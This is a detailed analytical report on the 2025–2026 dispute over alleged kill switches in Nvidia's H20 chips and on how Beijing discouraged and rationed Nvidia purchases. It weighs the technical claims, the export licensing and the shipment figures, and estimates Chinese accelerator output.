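Foster wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. Reuters reported that the second aim would be more technically complex. Foster thought it was time for detailed discussions with chipmakers, in which he would ask, "How would you actually implement this?" Nobody had yet built a feature to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and the Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored ten days later, did not include one in its immediate requirements.

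Even tracking was not widely used. Two people told Reuters that Google tracked AI chips across its own data centers, where it also ran the networks. Tracking a chip in a customer's data center is harder, and Nvidia had publicly claimed that it could not track its products after selling them.

The CAC may also have drawn on the 2024 CNAS report, which Chinese state media later cited, though CNAS thought its scheme still needed substantial hardware work. It is therefore fair to call the components of location tracking "mature", but an exaggeration to say the same of remote shutdown.

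Proving that the H20 had a remote kill switch would require evidence that Nvidia had designed one, that chips shipped to China contained it, and that someone outside the customer's data center could trigger it. Neither Foster nor CNAS claimed any of this.

### The arguments in Chinese state media

Meng Fanzhe, a commentary editor at the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, posted a commentary called "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" to the paper's WeChat commentary account, along with a video version. He ended it by inviting readers to share their opinions. The day after the summons, news outlets around the world reported that the People's Daily had published the commentary, but the newspaper never printed it, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media.

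Official commentaries in the printed paper convey the consensus of the party leadership. By publishing Meng's commentary on WeChat instead, the paper could put pressure on Nvidia without committing the leadership to the accusation. The commentary was still official in some ways, but it is poor evidence that party leaders had concluded the H20 was unsafe.

The technology site GIXtools quotes Meng's examples of what a failure might look like: an electric car loses power on the highway, a screen goes black during remote surgery, and a phone payment fails at a supermarket checkout. The H20 is a data-center accelerator, so the car, the operating theatre and the phone would not contain one. They could fail this way only if they depended on a remote service running on H20s, and a sensibly designed car would keep its power if that service went down. The payment example is more plausible. Meng also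 called on Nvidia to produce "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

On 10 August, Yuyuantiantan, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a more technical article. *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) describes several ways Nvidia could build an off switch. The simplest is an extra circuit in the part of the H20 that manages its power. After a set running time, or at a certain temperature or voltage, the circuit would cut power to the processor or change its voltage enough to make it malfunction. The article suggests that Nvidia could make chips for China shut down after 500 hours of use.

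Five hundred hours is about three weeks of continuous running. Chinese customers had been buying H20s since late 2023, so they would have noticed such a short timer well before August 2025. A much longer timer is possible, but it would serve Washington poorly, because Nvidia would have to set the shutdown time at the factory, years before anyone knew whether a crisis would come.

Another method would be to change the chip's startup firmware, which could check the chip's location or authorisation and then refuse to start it, turn off some features or limit performance. This is essentially the operating licence that American researchers had proposed. The article adds that a backdoor in the H20 would cause no "collateral damage" elsewhere, because Nvidia made the chip almost exclusively for China. This is one of the article's better arguments, because Nvidia's warnings about hospitals and air-traffic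 systems around the world are less persuasive for a chip sold mostly in one country.

The author considers software the most flexible route. More than four million developers use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and customers have to install new software to get its latest features. An update to the driver, the program through which a computer controls the chip, could activate a hidden function. With an internet connection, the software could also report the chip's location, copy files or record keystrokes. An operator could partly protect itself by delaying updates and testing them on isolated machines, but it would still depend on Nvidia for software, whether or not the chip contains a switch.

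An expert at Qianxin, a Chinese security company, told the author that a hardware backdoor for disabling a chip would be relatively easy to add during production, though expensive. The author reports no tests of an H20 and does not claim to have found a suspicious circuit, firmware routine or update. Reuters accurately summarised the article as saying that Nvidia chips "could" be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor.

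The article, however, overstates the American government's role by presenting proposals from CNAS, a think tank, as a mechanism that the United States had systematically designed. It cites CNAS's idea of easing export rules for companies that built in the controls and concludes that Washington's decision to allow H20 sales "raises significant concerns", but it gives no evidence that Nvidia had accepted such a deal.

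The last part of the article criticizes the H20's performance and energy efficiency. It puts the chip's overall computing power at about 20 percent of the H100's. It also calculates the H20's efficiency at 0.37 trillion operations a second per watt, below a Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5 trillion. The low efficiency results largely from the American export rules. A buyer could accept these objections without believing that the chip has a backdoor. The article ends by reminding consumers that they can choose not to buy it.

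### Nvidia's case against a built-in switch

Nvidia denied the accusation on the day of the summons and published a longer reply on 5 August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Reber had previously worked on cybersecurity for the US government, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

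Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese, and Reber was answering people in both China and the United States. He also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips through hardware, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and spent most of the post arguing that they should not.

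Reber argues that a secret way into a chip is a vulnerability whatever its purpose. An update could not remove a control that Nvidia had hardwired, so anyone who learned how to trigger it could disable the chips of customers uninvolved in the original dispute.

He contrasts this with the response to Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws disclosed in 2018 that could let a program read data it should not have been able to access. Governments and companies hurried to fix those flaws, and he thinks it would be perverse for a government to order new ones. He says good security depends on several layers of protection, so that no single failure can bring down a system, and that a kill switch would bypass those layers by design.

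This is a strong argument against a single hidden command that stops every chip. It is weaker against the published licensing designs, which Reber does not discuss. In Petrie's scheme, for example, a stolen licence would work on only one chip, though the keys that sign licences would still be a target. Nvidia's customers already depend on the secrecy of a similar key, the one that signs its firmware. Anyone who stole it could sign harmful firmware but would still have to get it onto the chips.

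Both sides drew on the history of the Clipper Chip, which was meant to let the American government listen to encrypted calls. Reber presents its flaws as proof that built-in access weakens security for everyone. But the best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. It is therefore better evidence that determined owners may get around a kill switch than that strangers will seize it. Yuyuantiantan concluded that Washington had learned from Clipper to pursue backdoors quietly, but offered no example involving an AI chip.

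### The comparison with finding a lost phone

Supporters of a GPU kill switch sometimes compare it to the features that let people find or remotely erase a lost phone. Reber rejects the comparison because the phone's user controls those features. He is right that this is the most important difference, since a smuggler would leave an optional export-control switch off.

But phones also show that optional features can depend on controls that the user cannot remove. When an iPhone's owner turns on Apple's Find My, Apple's servers will refuse to activate the phone for anyone else, even after a thief has erased it. A great many people carry such phones without the disaster that Reber predicts for hardware controls, so his heading that such controls are "always a bad idea" is too sweeping. A Chinese buyer has reason to fear a lock that serves somebody else and that the buyer never agreed to.

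Outsiders can also learn about a customer's chips through monitoring the customer has agreed to. In 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, inside the network of state-owned China Telecom. It found them through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that data-center operators can install to monitor their own machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, outsiders can often reach the program, sometimes without a password.

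Lava relied on monitoring software that the operator had left exposed, not on a backdoor. It could not determine the chips' physical location, and nothing in the account suggests it could have stopped them. The case supports Chinese caution about monitoring software, but the operator could have solved the problem by blocking outside connections or removing the program.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

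About two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities used them only for selected shipments under investigation because of a high risk of illegal diversion to China. The Nation (Thailand)'s *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) carried the report in detail.

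Five people in the server supply chain also knew of the trackers. They said the devices were usually in the packaging of servers that contained Nvidia or AMD chips and came from companies such as Dell and Super Micro. Two of them described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities used trackers on such shipments or when they had started. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau typically takes part, and Homeland Security investigators and the FBI may also take part. American investigators had used trackers on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts, for decades.

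Nvidia responded, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." That is compatible with the report, because an investigator can add a tracker to a box anywhere along the shipping route without the chipmaker's help. Such a tracker normally has its own battery and radio, and it transmits its own location, so it may not show where the chips are if the two have been separated. A suspicious buyer can search for it and throw it away. One person told Reuters they had seen videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers.

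A tracking function in the chip, by contrast, could be present in every unit with the same design or firmware, and the owner could not physically remove it. It would last as long as the chip and need no battery, though it would need a network connection to answer a location check. Nvidia would have to build it or sign the firmware for it. Combined with a lock, it could also stop the customer from using the chip, which a tracker in the packaging cannot do.

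The report therefore does not support the claim about the H20. The investigators were tracking goods they suspected smugglers of diverting, whereas Nvidia sold H20s openly to Chinese customers. Still, the report confirmed that American agencies were willing to hide devices in shipments of computer hardware, as the Snowden documents had shown more than a decade earlier. A Chinese official who already distrusted Nvidia's supply chain would have found it hard to treat the report and the claim as unrelated.

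### Whether the H20 has a switch

No regulator, laboratory or independent researcher is known to have published proof of a remote off switch in the H20, and the CAC does not appear to have announced a finding. A year after the summons, The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) still referred only to Chinese regulators' "concerns" that Nvidia's chips could pose security risks. The CAC can act faster, since it announced its ruling on Micron less than two months after opening that review. It may have found nothing, kept a result secret or only wanted to give a warning. Chen notes that a summons can end without further action, as one involving Walmart did in March 2025.

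The Wire China also found signs that parts of the Chinese defence sector still wanted Nvidia's products. Since 2022, at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won bids to supply organisations on the US Entity List or with military ties, including a unit of the People's Liberation Army. In some tenders, buyers requested Nvidia chips or hardware with matching specifications. These buyers would have more to lose than most customers from a foreign kill switch. But the records include purchases from before the summons and do not show that every deal included Nvidia chips. A military laboratory might also know no more about Nvidia's firmware than any other customer.

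The lack of a published demonstration is somewhat better evidence that no switch exists. A researcher could prove there is one with a single H20 that stops on command. Chinese specialists had been able to buy the chip since late 2023, and they could watch its network traffic, study its software and take it apart. Their government would probably have welcomed a discovery. A crude switch, such as one that regularly contacts a server in the United States, is therefore unlikely. The lack of a demonstration is much weaker evidence against a function that stays dormant until it receives a secret signal.

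Suppose the firmware stopped the chip when it received one particular 128-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers every second would need roughly 10²² years to try all of the approximately 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Reading the source code might reveal the check in an afternoon, but outsiders do not have it. Specialists can reconstruct part of a program's behaviour from its machine code, but the work is slow, and a hidden check can look like an ordinary error-handling routine.

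Inspecting the hardware is also difficult. The H100, from the same generation as the H20, has 80 billion transistors. An inspector can photograph a chip's circuits layer by layer, but this destroys the chip and doesn't verify any other chip. Even a perfect inspection would be valid only until the next firmware update, which Nvidia could sign the following day.

Nvidia therefore could not have fully proved that the H20 was safe, even if its denial was completely true, but it could have offered more than a denial. It could have let Chinese inspectors read the firmware's source code, as Huawei had done for Britain. The British inspectors found it hard to confirm that the equipment was running the code they had read, so Nvidia would also have needed a reliable way to match the two. Nvidia could also have designed future chips to accept new firmware only if both it and the customer had signed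 it. A Chinese operator could then have refused any update it distrusted, though it would still have had to trust the hardware.

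## August 2025 to October 2026: how Beijing discouraged and rationed Nvidia purchases

The CAC could reduce Nvidia's sales in China without proving its suspicions about the H20. Within two weeks of the summons, Chinese officials were advising companies to avoid the chip. Over the following year, they ordered companies to cancel purchases, stopped shipments at the border and began requiring a permit for each purchase of the more powerful H200.

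Most of what is known about these steps comes from the Financial Times, Bloomberg, Reuters and The Information, an American technology publication. Their reporters relied on unnamed people at the companies or close to the regulators. Each date in the table is therefore usually the date of the first report, and the reasons are those that sources attributed to officials or that reporters inferred.

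| Date | Instrument | Chip | Buyers | Reported reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Letters and meetings discouraging purchases | H20 | Technology companies, with a stronger warning for government and security work | Security; Chinese chips were available | Bloomberg and Reuters, unnamed sources |
| September 2025 | CAC instruction to stop testing and cancel orders | RTX Pro 6000D | Alibaba, ByteDance and others | Chinese chips had improved | Financial Times, unnamed sources |
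| October 2025 | Customs inspections | H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, later other advanced chips | Importers | Enforcing the guidance; later, smuggling | Financial Times, unnamed sources |
| November 2025 | Condition on state funding | All foreign AI chips | Data centers with state money | Removing foreign technology from important systems | Reuters, unnamed sources |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Proposed quota of Chinese chips with each purchase | H200 | Technology companies | Supporting Chinese chipmakers | Reuters and The Information, unnamed sources |
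| 7 January 2026 | Temporary halt on orders | H200 | Technology companies | Preventing early stockpiling | The Information, unnamed sources |
| 8 January 2026 | Bar on sensitive users | H200 | Military, government agencies, critical infrastructure, state-owned companies | Security | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
| 13 January 2026 | Purchases only when "necessary"; customs refusals | H200 | Technology companies, with exceptions such as university laboratories | Protecting Chinese chipmakers | The Information and Reuters, unnamed sources |
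| 28 January 2026 | Approval to buy over 400,000 chips | H200 | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | Meeting demand for AI computing | Reuters, unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Customs ban | RTX 5090D V2 | Importers | Unclear | Press reports |
| July 2026 | Guidance allowing limited purchases | H200 | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others | Training needs | The Information, unnamed sources |
| August 2026 | Case-by-case import approvals | H200 | ByteDance and Tencent first | Limiting reliance on American technology | Financial Times, unnamed sources |

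### 2025: from advice to a ban in state-funded data centers

On 12 August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had written to a range of companies to discourage them from using the H20. In some of the letters, officials asked why the company needed the chip when Chinese ones were available, and whether it had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware. The warning applied especially to projects connected with the government or national security, as Inc. Russia also noted. Other companies could still buy the chip, but had to expect questions about it.

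Reuters reported the same day that officials had asked Tencent, ByteDance and other companies to explain their H20 purchases. One source said officials were worried that Nvidia might give Washington sensitive information about Chinese customers in its paperwork for American licences. This security concern was unrelated to kill switches. The Financial Times later reported that some senior officials had also taken offence when Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology.

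The CAC issued a firmer instruction in September, telling companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report relayed in NDTV Profit's *China Orders Firms To Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says*. Nvidia had designed this China-specific chip to comply with the American limits. The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* points out that the instruction went further than the earlier guidance, which concerned a different chip, the H20.

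It is less clear how much business the instruction stopped. The Financial Times wrote that several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the chips, while Reuters had reported a day earlier that demand was weak and some large firms did not want them.

The reported reason for the September instruction was commercial. A person familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that regulators increasingly felt Chinese chips were good enough. The regulators had asked Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese developers how their chips compared with Nvidia's. Vey-Sern Ling of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée thought a complete ban would show some confidence in Chinese supply but would probably still be a bargaining tool in trade talks. American and Chinese negotiators had just met in Madrid, and that same week China ruled that Nvidia had broken antitrust law when it bought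 the networking company Mellanox.

In October the Financial Times reported that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to inspect chip shipments. The officers first looked for H20s and RTX Pro 6000Ds that companies had ordered despite the guidance. Later they also looked for more powerful chips that smugglers were bringing in, in violation of American export controls.

In early November, Reuters reported the broadest measure of the year, a requirement that new data centers with any state funding use only Chinese AI chips. Owners of projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed and cancel plans to buy more. Officials would decide case by case about projects that were further along. The rule covered AMD and Intel chips as well as Nvidia's, so it did not depend on a defect specific to the H20.

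The reported removal order is the only step in the table that affected chips already inside Chinese buildings. Fear of a remote shutdown could explain it, but so could cost, because foreign chips are cheapest to replace in a half-built data center. The order reportedly applied to early-stage projects, whereas a kill switch would do the most immediate harm in a data center that was already running.

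### The American licence and the detour through the United States

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent. This made the choice harder for Beijing, because officials could tell companies that Chinese chips were about as good as the H20, but no Chinese chip matched the far more powerful H200.

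The export rule followed on 13 January 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials would now consider each licence application for a chip like the H200 on its merits, instead of normally refusing it. The same terms applied to the MI325X, a comparable accelerator from AMD.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes the rule's main conditions. Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer had procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the product "to verify its performance and security". The rule capped exports to China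 at half the volume the maker sold to American customers. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that up to a million chips could qualify.

Washington still needed a legal way to collect its 25 percent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Trump's earlier deal for a share of H20 revenue had raised doubts about whether it complied. A tariff on imports is legally safer, but the goods have to enter the country first. On 14 January Trump therefore signed an order placing a 25 percent tariff on certain chips "transshipped through the United States to other foreign countries", according to a White House official quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US sets tariff on certain chips as part of Nvidia-China deal* (2026).

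HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* reports that H200s bound for China first go from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to the United States, where a third-party laboratory tests them and the government charges a 25% tariff. H200s that stay in American data centers are exempt, so the import tariff is in practice a tax on exports. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese customers would pay about $27,000 a chip. At that price, the tariff would be about $6,750.

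Chinese officials reportedly feared that someone could tamper with the chips during this stop. The Snowden documents gave them a precedent for such tampering, and the American government was requiring every H200 for China to pass through its territory. The laboratory would also examine the chips' security. That is a reasonable check for an exporter to make, but a buyer who distrusts the exporter's government would not welcome it.

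Without Nvidia's help, an intelligence agency should be unable to load altered firmware there because of secure boot, but it could add a component to the circuit board that carries the chips or hide a tracker in the equipment. A Chinese buyer might find such additions by comparing the board with one from another source.

With Nvidia's help, an agency could install firmware containing a licence check or a dormant off switch. But Nvidia could do that just as easily in Taiwan, and could have done it to H20s that never passed through the United States. Routing chips through the country therefore increases the risk of tampering without Nvidia's knowledge, but hardly affects the risk that Nvidia itself builds in a switch.

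### January to May 2026: approval without deliveries

Chinese officials had started to prepare their response in December. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The officials asked how many H200s each company wanted and what it would use them for. Economic officials were now managing access to the H200, whereas the CAC had led the campaign against Nvidia's weaker chips.

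One proposal would have tied every H200 purchase to a fixed ratio of Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Croatian news site tportal in *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini*. If the ratio were one to one, a company that wanted 10,000 H200s would also have to buy 10,000 Chinese accelerators, so demand for Nvidia's chips would help fund its competitors' growth. Officials were still discussing the proposal in late January, according to Reuters, while Nvidia was planning to ship a first batch of 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock by mid-February.

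The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes a week of changes in Beijing's policy on H200 purchases. On 7 January The Information reported that Beijing had told companies to pause H200 orders because it did not want them stockpiling chips before it had settled the conditions. Bloomberg reported a day later that China expected to allow commercial purchases within the quarter but would still bar the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies from buying the chips because of security concerns.

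By 13 January officials had hardened their position, telling some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research laboratories. They told companies to buy the chips only when "necessary" but did not define the word. The vagueness meant that officials could relax the rule later without withdrawing it, but a company planning a data center could not tell whether its order would qualify.

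Chinese customs officers told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, Reuters reported. Sources also told the Financial Times that shipments had been delayed and refused, but they did not know whether the measure was temporary, according to Jacobs in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*.

The ban on sensitive users is the step most clearly linked to fear of foreign control, since it separates buyers by how much harm a compromised chip could do. It seems to have had gaps. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, awarded two contracts in January 2026 for access to servers with eight H200s each. In October it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan. A Reuters investigation, republished in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records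 show* (2026), found the contracts in procurement records.

All the suppliers were Chinese companies, and the records give few details about where they got the chips. The chips may have bypassed the licensed channel that Beijing was regulating. The university could perhaps also have claimed the research exception. Still, if Chinese officials had enforced a strict ban on H200s for anyone with military ties, this university should have been among the first buyers they stopped.

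On 28 January Reuters reported that Chinese officials had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent while Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was visiting China. Other companies were waiting for later approvals, according to the story, which The Business Times published as *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*. Nobody outside the government knew what criteria officials were using.

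By May, about ten Chinese firms had American clearance to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters. A company needed a licence from Washington and permission from Beijing, and permission to buy a quantity of chips was apparently not enough to get a particular shipment through Chinese customs. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

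In the same month, Chinese customs reportedly banned the RTX 5090D V2, a graphics card that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market with less memory than its predecessor. The card is meant for gamers but can also run smaller AI models. The ban extended the pressure on Nvidia from data-center accelerators to a consumer product.

### July and August 2026: the first H200s reach the mainland

Beijing eased its position in July. The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they might be allowed to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

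Restricting the H200 to training makes technical sense, because that is where the H200 was most useful and Chinese chips were weakest. It would also leave the growing market for inference to Chinese makers. The restriction is harder to explain as protection against a foreign kill switch, because a switch that stopped the H200s would interrupt the training of China's best models.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Washington was still approving more buyers, and had cleared ZTE Kangxun Telecom and the server maker Maginfra to buy H200s, according to a Reuters report relayed by Forkast.

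In August the Financial Times reported the first substantial deliveries of H200s, about 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent. A few other companies could soon receive similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had told customers they could order H200 servers again. The NDRC still had to approve each purchase.

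Officials also told companies to keep most of their licensed H200s off the mainland and to send the chips to Hong Kong, which had almost no data center space for them. The city's 47 data centers had a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts, and a server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts. A company with 75,000 H200s would need 9,375 servers and about 94 megawatts, roughly a sixth of the city's total capacity. A new group of data centers meant to relieve the shortage was not due to open until 2029.

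American rules made it difficult to send the chips elsewhere. According to the Federal Register (2026), the more generous licensing policy covered exports from the United States to China and Macau. Officials would still normally refuse a license if a company headquartered in China wanted the chips for a data center in Malaysia, for example. Hong Kong counts as part of China under American export rules, so the chips could go there, but they would be of little use there.

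Sending Nvidia chips to Hong Kong would offer little protection against a remote shutdown. A kill switch would work as well there as in Shenzhen, though an outage might affect fewer mainland systems. The instruction would do more to help Chinese chipmakers, because it left space in mainland data centers for their products.

### Chips ordered, licensed, cleared and delivered

Reports about the H200 give numbers from 10,000 to 3.4 million, partly because they count chips at different stages and partly because some include AMD's chips. The main figures are these:

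| Stage | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Orders by Chinese companies, December 2025 | over 2 million | H200s |
| American licences requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD chips |
| American licences granted in the same period | 879,868 | Nvidia and AMD chips |
| Chinese approval, January 2026 | over 400,000 | H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent |
| Chinese allowance, July 2026 | under 200,000 | H200s for all companies |
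| Deliveries to the mainland by November 2026 | about 10,000 each for several companies | H200s |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | H200s |

The American licensing figures come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. The US approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee drew attention to 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to the current list only in June, after BIS had granted the licences, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

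Companies requested almost four chips for every one licensed. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. The requests are a poor measure of what companies would have bought, because a company that expects rationing has good reason to ask for more than it needs. Bloomberg had reported in January, for example, that Alibaba was ready to order more than 200,000 H200s.

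Sources disagree about how many H200s each company could import under its American licence. The Financial Times put the allowance at up to 100,000 per company, but the committee's total for Tencent was 150,000. The individual records show that the committee's total combines Nvidia and AMD licences. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that Nvidia could ship 75,000 chips to Tencent and AMD a similar number to a Tencent subsidiary. ByteDance had a similar pair of licences, while Alibaba's 75,000 chips were all from Nvidia.

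The best figure for each of these three companies is therefore 75,000 H200s as of May. The number recurs so often that it looks like a limit on what one supplier could send to one buyer. The Financial Times' higher figure might include licences that BIS granted after May, or it might be a source's approximation.

On these records, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together had American permission for about 225,000 H200s. Beijing's approval in January covered more than 400,000 for the same three companies, so at that stage Washington's limit was the tighter one on paper. By July Beijing was reportedly considering fewer than 200,000 for all Chinese buyers, which was less than these three could import under their American licences. The actual deliveries were smaller still. The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August were 5 percent of the January approval. (Tom's Hardware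 gives 2.5 percent, which counts only one of the two deliveries.)

Nvidia's accounts suggest that it sold more chips than the reported deliveries. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion in H200 sales to China, according to Business Today. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips. Sales in the previous quarter were less than 1 percent of data-center revenue, which would add fewer than 40,000 chips. If "several" companies means four or five, the reported deliveries of 10,000 chips to each account for only about half of the October quarter's sales.

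Both sets of figures could be right. Nvidia may have counted chips that Chinese customers bought and kept in Hong Kong, and the average price may have been higher than $27,000. Small quantities also reached the mainland through intermediaries, according to a Reuters story that CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Even on the most generous reading, by the end of October Nvidia had sold Chinese customers about 130,000 of the more than two million H200s they had ordered.

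The reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with the licensing records. At least 225,000 of the 879,868 licensed chips were AMD's, which leaves at most about 655,000 for Nvidia. Exports to Hong Kong also require an American licence, so the stockpile would account for nearly all the Nvidia chips licensed by May, and almost all of it must have arrived after Kessler's testimony in mid-July. BIS may have granted many more licences over the summer, or Reuters' two sources may have included chips that Nvidia was holding elsewhere for Chinese customers. In August the Financial Times put Nvidia's stock of such chips at about 500,000, and Tom's Hardware's account of that report does not place them in Hong Kong.

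Nvidia had built several hundred thousand H200s for China that were not running in Chinese data centers, and by late November it had stopped shipping more. Scarcity drove up prices on the mainland. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier.

Companies also tried to buy weaker chips. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. The companies wanted the cards mainly for inference, which officials had hoped to reserve for Chinese processors. According to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, Nvidia warned that it might not be able to fill the orders, and one source said partners might receive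 only 5 to 10 percent of what they requested. The card performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which the CAC had told companies to stop buying thirteen months earlier.

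## 2025 and 2026: how much computing power Chinese chipmakers have added

While Beijing was delaying H200 imports, Huawei could not make Ascend accelerators fast enough to meet Chinese demand. It produced about 800,000 in 2025 and should produce about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Far fewer H200s reached the mainland. But an Ascend's peak computing speed is only about half to four-fifths that of an H200, and many of the Ascends made so far contain processors or memory from Taiwan and South Korea.

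### The suppliers and their market shares

Huawei sells Ascend chips on cards and in large systems. Cambricon, a Beijing company that specialises in AI chips, is its best-known independent rival. Alibaba has a chip subsidiary called T-Head, and Baidu has one called Kunlunxin. Newer designers include Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX. Most depend on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, though some Chinese companies also order chips abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu in November 2026, after Washington closed a route that had let foundries supply Chinese designers without a licence.

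The broker Everbright Securities estimates that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS estimates that all Chinese chipmakers together had 40 percent in 2025 and thinks their share could reach nearly 90 percent in 2028. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* gives both estimates but does not specify whether the shares are measured in chips or money.

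Huawei's market share depends on whether it is measured in units, revenue or computing power. If a company buys one H200 at the reported $27,000 and one Ascend 950DT, Huawei's strongest chip of 2026, at the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes, Huawei has half the units, 43 percent of the revenue and 34 percent of the computing power. Its share among Chinese makers also varies by measure. The two market shares imply that it had about half of domestic suppliers' sales, while Epoch AI puts its share of domestic computing output at 80 percent.

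Chinese chipmakers' market share also depends on how many foreign chips enter the country. If Beijing keeps Nvidia's H200 out, they could approach 90 percent of recorded sales without making many more chips.

### How many chips, by three estimates

Early in 2025, Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910 chips that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The Council on Foreign Relations later tested a deliberately generous scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate at the time, but Epoch AI now also estimates 800,000 for that year.

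Even in the generous case, Huawei would have only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026, because Nvidia's output was growing too and its chips were improving faster.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 chip output by adding up how many chips each of its sources of memory could support. The median estimate of 1.5 million chips agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. Epoch AI estimates that these chips would have less than 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia will ship, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of its range.

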